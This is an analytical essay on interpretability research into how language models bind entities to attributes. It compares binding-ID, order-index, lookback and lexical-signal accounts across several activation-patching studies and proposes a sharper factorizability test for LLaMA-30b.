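For a list of one-to-one pairs, an order index and an abstract tag lead to the same predictions. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* treats the two as interchangeable in such lists.

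The PARALLEL task, which names both people and then both countries, does not help determine whether the binding ID is an order number. The word "respectively" means that the two lists match by order, so a model can solve the task by counting.

A useful test needs a text that mentions people and their countries in different orders, such as "Alice, whose friend Bob lives in Thailand, lives in France". Alice is the first person named, but France is the second country. An intermediate possibility is that the model numbers the people and copies each person's number to the right country. The representation of France would then contain "first" because Alice was named first.

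| Account | France's label in the ordinary text | France's label in the nested sentence | Country matched to Alice in the nested sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate counts | first | second | Thailand |
| Owner's number copied to the country | first | first | France |
| Abstract tag for each pair | Alice's tag | Alice's tag | France |

A model that understands the nested sentence can't be relying on separate counts alone. It could still be using numbers as its tags.

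### Steps along an order direction

The texts in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* list seven objects in seven boxes, starting with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with a phrase such as "Box Z contains the". The researchers collected the activations at the box's letter in this last phrase from 1,000 texts. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as layer 8, the activations lined up along the first component in the order the boxes appeared in the text.

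To test whether the model uses this direction, they asked about the first box and pushed its activation along the component in equal steps. If the direction encodes order, one step should make the model treat the box as the second in the list, two steps as the third, and so on. This is what happened in one of their examples:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
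| Object at that place in the list | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The researchers explain the repeated "map" by supposing that each place in the list covers a range of values. For example, the second place might run from 2 to 4, the third from 4 to 8, the fourth from 8 to 9 and the fifth from 9 to 11. An activation that starts at 1 and moves in steps of 2.1 would then reach 3.1, 5.2, 7.3 and 9.4, landing in the third range twice and skipping the fourth.

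On average, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place. The researchers found the same pattern with other relations, such as people selling or moving things, and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It also appeared when they replaced the equal steps with the average difference between places. This version resembles Feng and Steinhardt's mean intervention, but it changes the entity in the question and leaves the context unchanged.

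Later boxes also have higher token positions, so the direction might have encoded token position instead of order. One control inserted copies of a fixed phrase, "the PC is in Box Z", so that the second box in one text had the same token position as the third box in another. The order direction was still clearly visible. Another control put filler words of varying length before the list. The component correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. However, the filler moves every item equally, so this control leaves the distances between items unchanged.

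The most convincing control put a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair. One step along the direction still moved the answer to the second object, whereas a shift of a few tokens would have landed on an "ah".

Another experiment fits particularly well with the idea that the model counts objects and boxes separately. The researchers rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes kept their order but had no relation to each other, for example by saying that the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". The positions of objects and boxes along the component still correlated strongly, only slightly less than in the original lists. If the component encoded a tag that the model gives only to bound pairs, most of this correlation should have disappeared. However, the objects and boxes still appeared in pairs, and a model might tag neighbours by default in case a later sentence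 relates them.

Lists with several objects per box are harder to interpret. In one, seven objects share three boxes, so the seventh object is in the third box. Matching objects and boxes were still closer along the component than arbitrary pairs, which suggests that an object's value partly reflects its box. But both sequences run from left to right, so counting objects and boxes separately would also put late objects near late boxes.

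All of these measurements come from the question, so they show that the model looks up an attribute by the queried entity's order, but not what it stored at the coffee or the box while reading. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred the change in binding from the answers and did not observe how order and binding IDs interact.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the order indices from the story to the answer. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Each group consists of a person, a container and a drink, with the drink last.

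The researchers call the pattern they found a lookback. The model copies the same piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored beside information that may be needed later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When attention matches the pointer to the address, it brings the payload forward. To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model performs two lookbacks in a row:

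1. While reading, it gives every person, container and drink an order index. It copies the indices of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address.
2. It copies the same two indices from the question to the final token, where they form a pointer.
3. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the drink's own index, "second".
4. This index becomes the pointer for another lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee".

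The researchers located these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by swapping activations one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment:

| Layers | Token | What the activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | People and containers | Their order indices |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The indices of the person and container, and the drink's own index |
| 34–52 | Final token | The index of the right drink |
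| After 56 | Final token | The drink itself |

Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from a source story, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink, into a target story, where it was "coffee", the second drink. When they copied the activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea" every time. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the target story. The activations between layers 34 and 52 must have encoded something like "the first drink", since a copy of the word "tea" would have produced "tea".

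Another swap kept each drink but changed its place, the reverse of the factorizability test, which changed the item and kept its place. The source story had the same two sentences in the opposite order, so beer was still Bob's but came second. Copying both drinks' activations from the source story into the target story at layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink. The result also can't come from a record of the owner's name, because Bob filled the bottle with beer in both stories.

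These swaps would work equally well if each drink had its own count or a number copied from its owner. A further pair of experiments helps to separate these possibilities. Prakash and colleagues took the activations of the people and containers from a story that introduced them in the opposite order, which made Carla and the cup "first" and Bob and the bottle "second". In one version they froze the drinks' activations, and in the other they let the model recompute them. The predicted answers about Carla's cup are:

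| Account | Drinks frozen | Drinks recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks numbered by their own order | beer | beer |
| Owner's number copied to the drink | beer | coffee |

The swap changed the answer to "beer" when the drinks were frozen, but no longer did so reliably when they were recomputed. Prakash and colleagues ran the comparison to check that the pointer and the address come from the same source, but it is also good evidence against separate counts for people and drinks. If "coffee" had been "second" only because it was the second drink, renumbering the people would have broken the match in both versions.

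Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results, as did Qwen with three groups per story. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the 70B model encoded an order index at the final token in nearly the same layers, 33 to 51. However, the index occupied a different subspace (a different set of directions), so the model may not use the same code for "first" in every kind of text.

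### Entities and relations in a grid

One number is enough to link Alice to France, but many texts state several facts about the same entity. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with three entities and four relations. For example, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair each have their own four countries. Each country needs two indices, one for the product and one for the relation.

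The researchers used partial least squares to look for a few directions that predict these indices in the activations at the country tokens. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other. Each cell held the attribute for one combination of entity and relation, such as the second product and the second relation.

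The method searches for directions that predict the indices, so a grid in the resulting picture is weak evidence by itself. The interventions are stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation around the plane, and the model gave that attribute the highest score when the activation was in its proper cell. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

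The shuffling control tests whether the relation index is just the attribute's place in its sentence. Dai and colleagues kept the first entity's four relations in their original order and rearranged those of the other two. If birthplace is the first relation in the text, it keeps index 1 even where a later person's birthplace comes third. The grid remained, with some displacement. Directions learned from the original texts predicted the indices in the shuffled ones with an R² of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and directions learned from the shuffled texts did about as well on the originals.

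As a rough calculation, suppose the first and third attributes trade places for two of the three entities, and a probe predicts the entity index perfectly but uses the attribute's place in the sentence as the relation index. Its squared errors for the relation add up to 16, against a total variation of 15, so its R² is about −0.07. Averaging this with the perfect entity score of 1 gives about 0.47. The reported scores are much higher, so the activations must identify the relation by something other than the attribute's place in the sentence.

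Dai and colleagues also separated the mentions of each entity. In one text, a window, a glass and a keyboard each get one country before the text returns to the window. The window's second country is the fourth in the text, yet its activations still indicate the first entity. This is hard to explain if the model only counts countries, and it suggests that the attribute takes its number from the entity. However, the researchers only read the indices out here and did not change them to see how the model's answers would respond.

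The control for meaning suggests that the coordinates combine the order in which the text introduces relations with some of the relations' content. Some texts used relations with similar meanings, such as a job that someone "works as" and one that he "serves as", followed by two jobs he dislikes. A pure order number would not depend on what the relations mean, but attributes with similar relations had similar representations in the grid's subspace. This pattern was much less clear in a random subspace.

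"Number" may also be too strong a word. The probes predicted unevenly spaced labels, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27, almost as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so Dai and colleagues conclude that the model encodes order without exact values. With so few labels, though, a probe with several directions could probably also fit values that don't follow the order. Testing the probe on labels such as 1, 27, 3 and 9 would check this.

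### A refutation or a description?

One can read these findings as refuting the idea that the binding ID is a symbol for a pair. The order direction in Llama2-7B is present even in lists of unrelated items, so it can't serve only to mark two things as belonging together. On this reading, the model tracks order for general reasons, and binding is a by-product that arises whenever related items come in matching order.

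The other reading is that a binding ID consists of an order index. A number copied from Alice to France meets the hypothesis's conditions for a tag, since it doesn't depend on the particular names and countries and both members of the pair carry it. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* leans toward this reading when it calls order information the "prototype" of binding IDs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does too when it describes Feng and Steinhardt's finding as an order ID.

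The mean interventions already implied that tags follow order in simple lists. If the model had given the first pair an arbitrary tag that varied from text to text, the differences between slots would have averaged out to almost nothing. The first pair must therefore get nearly the same tag every time.

The dispute is mostly about how the attribute gets its number. If the number comes from a separate count, the model binds nothing until it reads the question, and the binding ID hypothesis is wrong about what the model does while reading the context. If the number is copied from the entity, the hypothesis is right and the tag is a number. The lookback experiments favour copying, at least in large models reading short stories. The question is open for LLaMA-30b, because none of these studies tested it.

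### Reordered and revised pairs

The nested sentence about Alice and Bob, where France is the second country but belongs to the first person, allows a direct test. The test would replace the activations at the first country in an ordinary text about Carol and Dan with those at "France" from the nested sentence. If France has a number copied from its person, the model should place Carol, the first person, in France. If France has its own number, the model should link no country to Carol and two to Dan.

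The experiments by Prakash and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues come close to putting the first person's only attribute after the second person's, but neither does so. The lookback stories used by Prakash and colleagues reverse whole groups, so the first person still goes with the first drink. The shuffled texts used by Dai and colleagues rearrange relations within one entity.

Order can also stop matching binding when a text changes a pairing. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction then swaps the items of Box S and Box R. Box R is still the first box, but it now goes with the sock, the second object.

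The model cannot go back and change the activations at the earlier word "sock". It could write a new record of all the boxes after the swap instruction. Alternatively, it could leave the old tags in place and translate them when the question arrives. For a swap of slots 0 and 1, the translation is

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

A question about Box R starts with tag 0, converts it to 1 and retrieves the sock.

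The evidence favours translation. Copying activations at the full stop after the swap instruction affected only the box in question, while copying them at the final token had a stronger effect across all three boxes. Information about the sock also went from its original mention to the answer without passing through an updated record of Box R.

The researchers then altered the tags inside a group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B that help to select the right object. They shifted the tag in the query at the final token, the tags in the keys of the context, or both, and measured how often the most-attended tag changed to the other slot:

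| Change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Query only | 47% |
| Keys only | 31% |
| Query and keys | 12% |
| Random direction | 6% |

The tags behave roughly like a lock and key, in that changing either one breaks the match and changing both together mostly restores it. But the researchers estimated the tags for each slot by averaging over texts, so the tags may again be order numbers.

In another experiment, they copied only the attention pattern, from a text that listed Box S before Box R. This raised the score of the object at the newly selected place by 6.79. Copying the pattern from a text with the same order but different objects raised the new object's score by only 0.26. The heads therefore select a place in the text and don't carry the object. But attention weights are assigned to particular tokens, so this experiment can't show whether the heads found the place by an order number or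 by some other tag.

After the swap, Box R and the sock belong together, but their stored tags still differ. The tags seem to record where the text introduced each item, and the model seems to work out which item is needed in a separate step when it reaches the question. An order number is better suited to recording where an item was introduced than a symbol for "these two belong together". However, the experiment involved mainly single swaps, and a long series of changes might require something else.

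Tang and colleagues studied texts that add, remove or move objects among seven boxes. If Box 1 contains a peach and a later sentence puts a watch into it, the model has to name both. In CodeLlama-13B, they copied the final token's activations from a source text into a target text with different objects and sentence order. In the middle layers, this made the model name the objects in the target text whose places matched those of the correct objects in the source text. The same subspace worked for objects from the opening description and for those added later.

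Tang and colleagues shuffled the opening descriptions and the later additions separately, so the two places need not belong to the same box in the target text. If a box and all its contents shared a single tag, it would be hard to explain why the model follows each place separately. The result is consistent with the model first finding the places relevant to the question and then collecting the objects there.

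They also found no sign of a running record of all the boxes. Probes at the final token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 30% when they predicted which box each mentioned object was in.

Removal seems to work without changing the binding. The model marks the object as removed, wherever it is, which lowers the object's rank among the possible answers. This shortcut leads to predictable mistakes. When an object was removed from one box and later put into another, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for Llama-3.1-70B. When the instruction was to remove a hat from a box that did not contain it, CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of its actual box 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time.

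## Could the activations also carry the partner's identity?

Under the strict form of the binding ID hypothesis, an item's activations affect the answer only through the item itself and its tag. The tag can be an order index, but a record of the partner is incompatible with the hypothesis. If the activations at "France" also contained "Alice", and the model used this to answer questions about her, Feng and Steinhardt would have described only part of the mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models do use such records, especially in lists much longer than the two or three pairs in the 2023 experiments.

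### Three signals

Suppose a text lists what several people love, and the fourth entry is "Tim loves tea". A model could use three kinds of information to work out what Tim loves:

- The positional signal is the order index of the pair. Tim's pair is the fourth, so the model retrieves the fourth thing that somebody loves. Despite the name, this signal is not a token position.
- The lexical signal is the identity of the item in the question. The model looks for the word whose activations contain "Tim".
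- The reflexive signal is a pointer to the answer itself. The model has already worked out that it needs "tea" and uses the pointer to find that word in the text.

The reflexive signal seems redundant, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues explain it by the one-way flow of attention. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so its activations can contain his name, and a lexical search works for the question "What does Tim love?". It cannot work for "Who loves tea?", because the activations at "Tim" cannot contain a word that comes later. The model can take a detour instead:

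1. While reading, it copies a pointer to "Tim" into the activations at "tea".
2. When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves this pointer from the earlier "tea".
3. The pointer moves to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

The lexical and reflexive signals both require the later member of a pair to store something specific about the earlier one, which the strict hypothesis rules out.

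### One swap, four possible answers

In an ordinary text, all three signals lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from a source text into a target text, using pairs of texts like these:

| Place in the list | Target text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
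| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

The copied activations come from a question about Ann, who is second in the source text and loves pie. The model's answer in the target text then depends on what those activations contain:

| What the model uses | What it looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional signal | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical signal | Ann's pair | ale |
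| Reflexive signal | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing from the source | Tim's pair | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied activations might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. The researchers therefore changed Ann's pie in the source text to cod, which the target text does not mention. The model did not answer "cod", so the activations must have held a pointer that needed a match in the target text. When the researchers copied activations from the next layer, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

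### How the mixture changes along a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks and used lists of up to 20 groups. Most tasks link three items in each group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it did all ten.

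With 20 groups, the positional signal almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it indicated a group in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals explained many of the others. Some answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated. If it indicated the tenth group, for example, the model might answer with the item from the ninth or eleventh. The positional signal, though imprecise, therefore probably contributes to more than 20% of the answers.

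The model relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the answer came first in its group, mainly on the lexical signal when it came last, and on both when it was in the middle. The one-way flow of attention predicts this pattern.

Longer lists also contain more tokens, which could itself weaken the positional signal. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the 20-group texts, the results barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the length. As the filler grew towards 10,000 tokens, however, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became slightly more influential but also more diffuse.

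The signals also interact. When the lexical and positional signals indicated nearby groups, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional signal weaker. The reflexive signal suppressed a lexical signal that indicated a nearby group. When the positional signal agreed with whichever of the other two was dominant, the model consistently gave their shared answer.

### How well does a mixture fit?

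Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula to predict the model's whole distribution of answers. The score of the candidate in group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}.

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also gain from the positional signal. The curve's width σ depends on the place in the list. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals one for group i_L and zero for all others. The weights w set how much each signal counts, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with place.

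With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The researchers made 150 swaps for each combination in Gemma-2-2b-it, fitted the formula to 70% of the resulting distributions, and kept half of the remainder for the final test. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. These are the averages on the music task:

| Prediction | Similarity |
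|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three, with the positional signal confined to one group | 0.85 |
| Positional signal alone, spread over neighbouring groups | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive signals only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Positional signal alone, confined to one group | 0.44 |

The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 makes order look less important than it is. A prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers, so even assigning equal probability to every group scores better. The positional signal reaches 0.76 by itself when it can spread to neighbouring groups. The rise from 0.76 to 0.95 is a fairer measure of what the lexical and reflexive signals add, and it is still large.

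### Swaps at the attribute's own activations

Swaps at the last token show what information the model uses to look up its answer, but the strict hypothesis is about what it stored earlier, at the entity and the attribute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested this stored information, using swaps much closer to those of 2023.

In their example, the target text is "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q". They replaced the activations at both box letters with those at the same letters in a source text:

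| Source text | What changes at each letter | Question | Usual answer | Answer if the model uses the changed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is in box Q and the pen is in box A | Its order index | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q | The identity of its partner | Which box is the ball in? | Q | A |
| The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q | Its pointer to its partner | What is in box Q? | the ball | the pen |

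In the second row, only the partner changes. Under the strict hypothesis, this swap should have no effect.

It did have an effect in Gemma-2-2b-it, where all three swaps produced the predicted answers about as often as the corresponding swaps at the last token. The order index and the partner's identity influenced the answer in layers 12 to 19, and the pointer did so in layers 6 to 12.

The pointer probably matters earlier because the model needs an extra step to fetch it. To test this, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. When the answer came first in its pair, blocking attention from the item in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the item in the question to every item in the list, at every layer. The lexical signal evidently needs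 no such step, because the name to search for is already in the question.

*Shifting Mechanisms* looked for the partner's identity more directly, by training linear probes on the activations at the box letters in lists of 20 pairs. It used six versions of a model with 665 million parameters. The probes identified the object in the box about 99% of the time and the box's place in the list between 83% and 95% of the time. Guessing would give about 1% and 5%.

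A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers swapped last-token activations in the same six models, the lexical signal determined 47% to 72% of the answers, and the positional signal about 10% to 19%. These models therefore seem to use the partner's identity as well as store it.

### Order and identity within attention scores

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the two kinds of information inside individual attention heads. Here the query comes from the last token, and the keys come from the activations at the box letters. If part of a key depends on which object is in the box, those activations must contain the object's identity.

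The method compares keys that match the query in one respect with keys that do not:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

E is an average over many texts, and q kᵀ is the table of products of each number in the query with each number in the key. The subtraction cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common. To isolate order, the researchers always asked about the same object, shuffled the list, and compared the box in the right place with the others. To isolate identity, they compared the same box in two versions of a text that put different objects in it.

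The strongest directions in ΔC form a small subspace for each feature. In nine heads of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that often attend to the right box, order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten when the texts had nine pairs.

They then swapped these parts of the keys between the right box and another box. Swapping only the order part or only the identity part moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The method also worked on Qwen 3-4B.

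Because the dot product is additive, each score divides into an order part, an identity part and an unexplained remainder. In one head, identity seemed to contribute more than order, although the researchers note that this may be only because the identity subspace is larger.

These experiments measure attention rather than the model's answers, but they make the lexical signal more concrete. The heads match both an order feature and a lexical feature, and only the order feature could count as a binding ID.

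### What happens when the name is missing

The lexical and reflexive signals both need something in the text to match. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source question about a person missing from the target text, the lexical signal had nothing to match, and Gemma-2-2b-it relied on the positional signal instead. It did the same when the target text lacked the answer to the source question, such as "cod", so the reflexive signal had no match.

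*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) later created a similar situation on a larger scale, using lists of four facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat". Zhou replaced the last-token activations with those from a source text with entirely different names and foods. If the source question was about the third fact, for example, the model should answer with the third food in the target text. This happened in 80.9% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 72.0% in Gemma-3-4B and 51.3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

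Zhou concludes that models find a fact by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. This swap cannot show that the name plays no role, because with new names a lexical signal has nothing to match. Zhou's analysis of unaltered activations is more relevant. In the layers used for the swaps, the fact's place in the list explained between 29% and 66% of the variation between questions. Within a fixed set of names, adding the identity of the person in the question explained at most another 10 percentage points. The lexical part of the signal the model uses to find a fact may therefore be small in short lists, but even a small share of the variation can influence the answer.

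### How factorizability could hold anyway

Together, the results of Feng and Steinhardt and of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a model could pass the main part of the factorizability test while using a lexical signal, because the source text has its own names. Neither group draws this conclusion.

Suppose the stack at "France" contains the tag for slot 0 and the name Alice. The experimenter replaces it with the stack at "Italy", which contains the same tag and the name Carol. When the question is about Alice, no country's stack contains her name, so the model uses the tag instead and answers "Rome", as factorizability predicts.

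Some invented numbers show how little the loss of the name might matter. Let a capital gain 4 points if its country's tag matches the person in the question, and 2 points if the country's stack contains that person's name. Softmax then turns the points into probabilities, counting only the two countries in the altered context:

| Swap and question | Points for the country in slot 0 | Points for Thailand | Probability of the capital for slot 0 |
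|---|---|---|---|
| None, Alice | 6 (France) | 0 | 99.8% |
| Attribute, Alice | 4 (Italy) | 0 | 98.2% |
| Both, Alice | 0 (Italy) | 0 | 50% |
| Attribute, Carol | 2 (Italy) | 0 | 88% |
| Entity, Alice | 2 (France) | 0 | 88% |

The first three rows match LLaMA-30b's behavior. The log probability of the right answer falls by less than 0.02 from the first row to the second, a drop that would be too small to see in a plot.

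A lexical signal should show up in the last two rows. After the attribute swap, Carol's stack is not in the altered context, so she has no tag. But a question about her supplies her name, and Italy's stack contains it. With no competing tag, even a fairly weak lexical signal should favour Rome. Likewise, questions about Alice should still favour France after Carol has replaced her.

Feng and Steinhardt included both questions in their test. They mention no such preference and take the results as support for factorizability, which counts against a strong lexical signal in LLaMA-30b. A weak signal is harder to exclude, because if a matching name added half a point, Rome would get only 62% in the Carol row, which might look roughly even next to the much larger differences elsewhere.

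The mean interventions test the two signals against each other more directly. Exchanging the countries' tags gives France the tag that matches Bob. The exchange should leave any trace of Alice's name in France's activations, because the names average out when the experimenter estimates the difference between slots. LLaMA-30b's answers followed the tags in at least 97% of cases. The tag must therefore be stronger than any lexical signal, but a weaker lexical signal could still be present without changing the answers.

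The same reasoning weakens the evidence from SHAPES, where the text is "The square is red" and the question includes the colour. The answer, the shape, comes first in the pair, so the reflexive signal is expected. The activations at "red" would contain a pointer to "square". If a triangle replaces the square, the pointer has nothing to match, and the model can use the tag instead and answer "triangle". The successful swap therefore doesn't show that the colour's activations contain nothing about the original shape.

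### Do the later findings apply to LLaMA-30b?

A defender of the strict hypothesis can reply that the two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied newer, instruction-tuned models, mostly with 20 groups, and made most of their swaps at the last token in a single layer. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two pairs and replaced activations in the context at all layers.

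The argument from list length is the strongest part of this reply. In a list of two, every pair is first or last, where the positional signal dominates. The two studies therefore predict the same answers from a model in short texts, but they differ on whether a tag is the only binding information in the activations.

Models do differ in how much they rely on each signal. *Shifting Mechanisms* repeated the last-token swaps on 22 models, with 20 groups and 29 combinations of task and question. The positional signal was the most common of the three in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding (RoPE) throughout. The lexical or reflexive signal was the most common in all nine that vary the encoding between layers. These are some of the figures, as percentages of all answers:

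| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same throughout | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Same throughout | 28.8 | 16.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Same throughout | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Varies | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Varies | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 |

LLaMA-30b uses RoPE throughout, so it belongs with the models that rely most on order. Its lexical signal is plausibly weaker than that of a model like Gemma 4. LLaMA-30b could still have a lexical signal, though, because in nine of the 13 models with uniform encoding, the lexical and reflexive signals together accounted for more answers than the positional signal did.

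The objection about the site of the swap is less persuasive. In the swaps at the box letters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues intervened on the activations of the items themselves, as in the 2023 experiments, and found the partner's identity there. However, they ran these swaps on only one small model and one task, one layer at a time. Feng and Steinhardt had already found one exception in a 2023 model, on the multiple-choice task, where an option's activations seem to store its letter. The strict hypothesis therefore fails for some models and tasks, and it is uncertain whether it holds for LLaMA-30b on CAPITALS.

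### A factorizability test that could detect the lexical signal

A better test would keep every country in its slot and change only the person paired with it. It could follow the 2023 procedure, except that it would replace both countries' stacks at once. The target text would again pair Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. One source text would pair the countries with new people, such as Erin and Frank. Another would swap the original names, putting Bob in France and Alice in Thailand.

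The experimenter would then ask about Alice and subtract the log probability of Bangkok from that of Paris. With the invented points from before, the lead of Paris would be:

| Source of the countries' stacks | Tag only | Tag and name |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 6 | 6 |
| New owners (Erin–France, Frank–Thailand) | 6 | 4 |
| Exchanged owners (Bob–France, Alice–Thailand) | 6 | 2 |

The tag-only column assumes a model whose tag accounts for all 6 points. The important comparison is between new and exchanged owners. If foreign stacks merely disturb the model, both changes should reduce the lead by about the same amount. If the activations also carry a lexical signal, exchanging the owners should reduce the lead further, because Thailand's stack would then contain Alice's name. The test would detect this even if the model never changed its answer.

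The same swap can test for a reflexive signal with the reverse question, "Who lives in the capital of France?" After the swap, the pointer in France's stack would lead to Bob, while the tag would still lead to Alice.

The test should also cover longer lists, with the exchange in the middle, where the positional signal is weakest. A lexical signal that only narrows the lead in a list of two might reverse the answer in a list of 20. The exchanged pairs should sometimes be neighbours and sometimes far apart, since the signals affect each other at close range. A second version could also replace the full stop after each country, in case the model stores the owner's name there. The experimenter should run the test on both LLaMA-30b and a newer model. If only the newer model showed the effect, the disagreement between the 2023 and 2025 results would come from the models and not from the choice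 of names.
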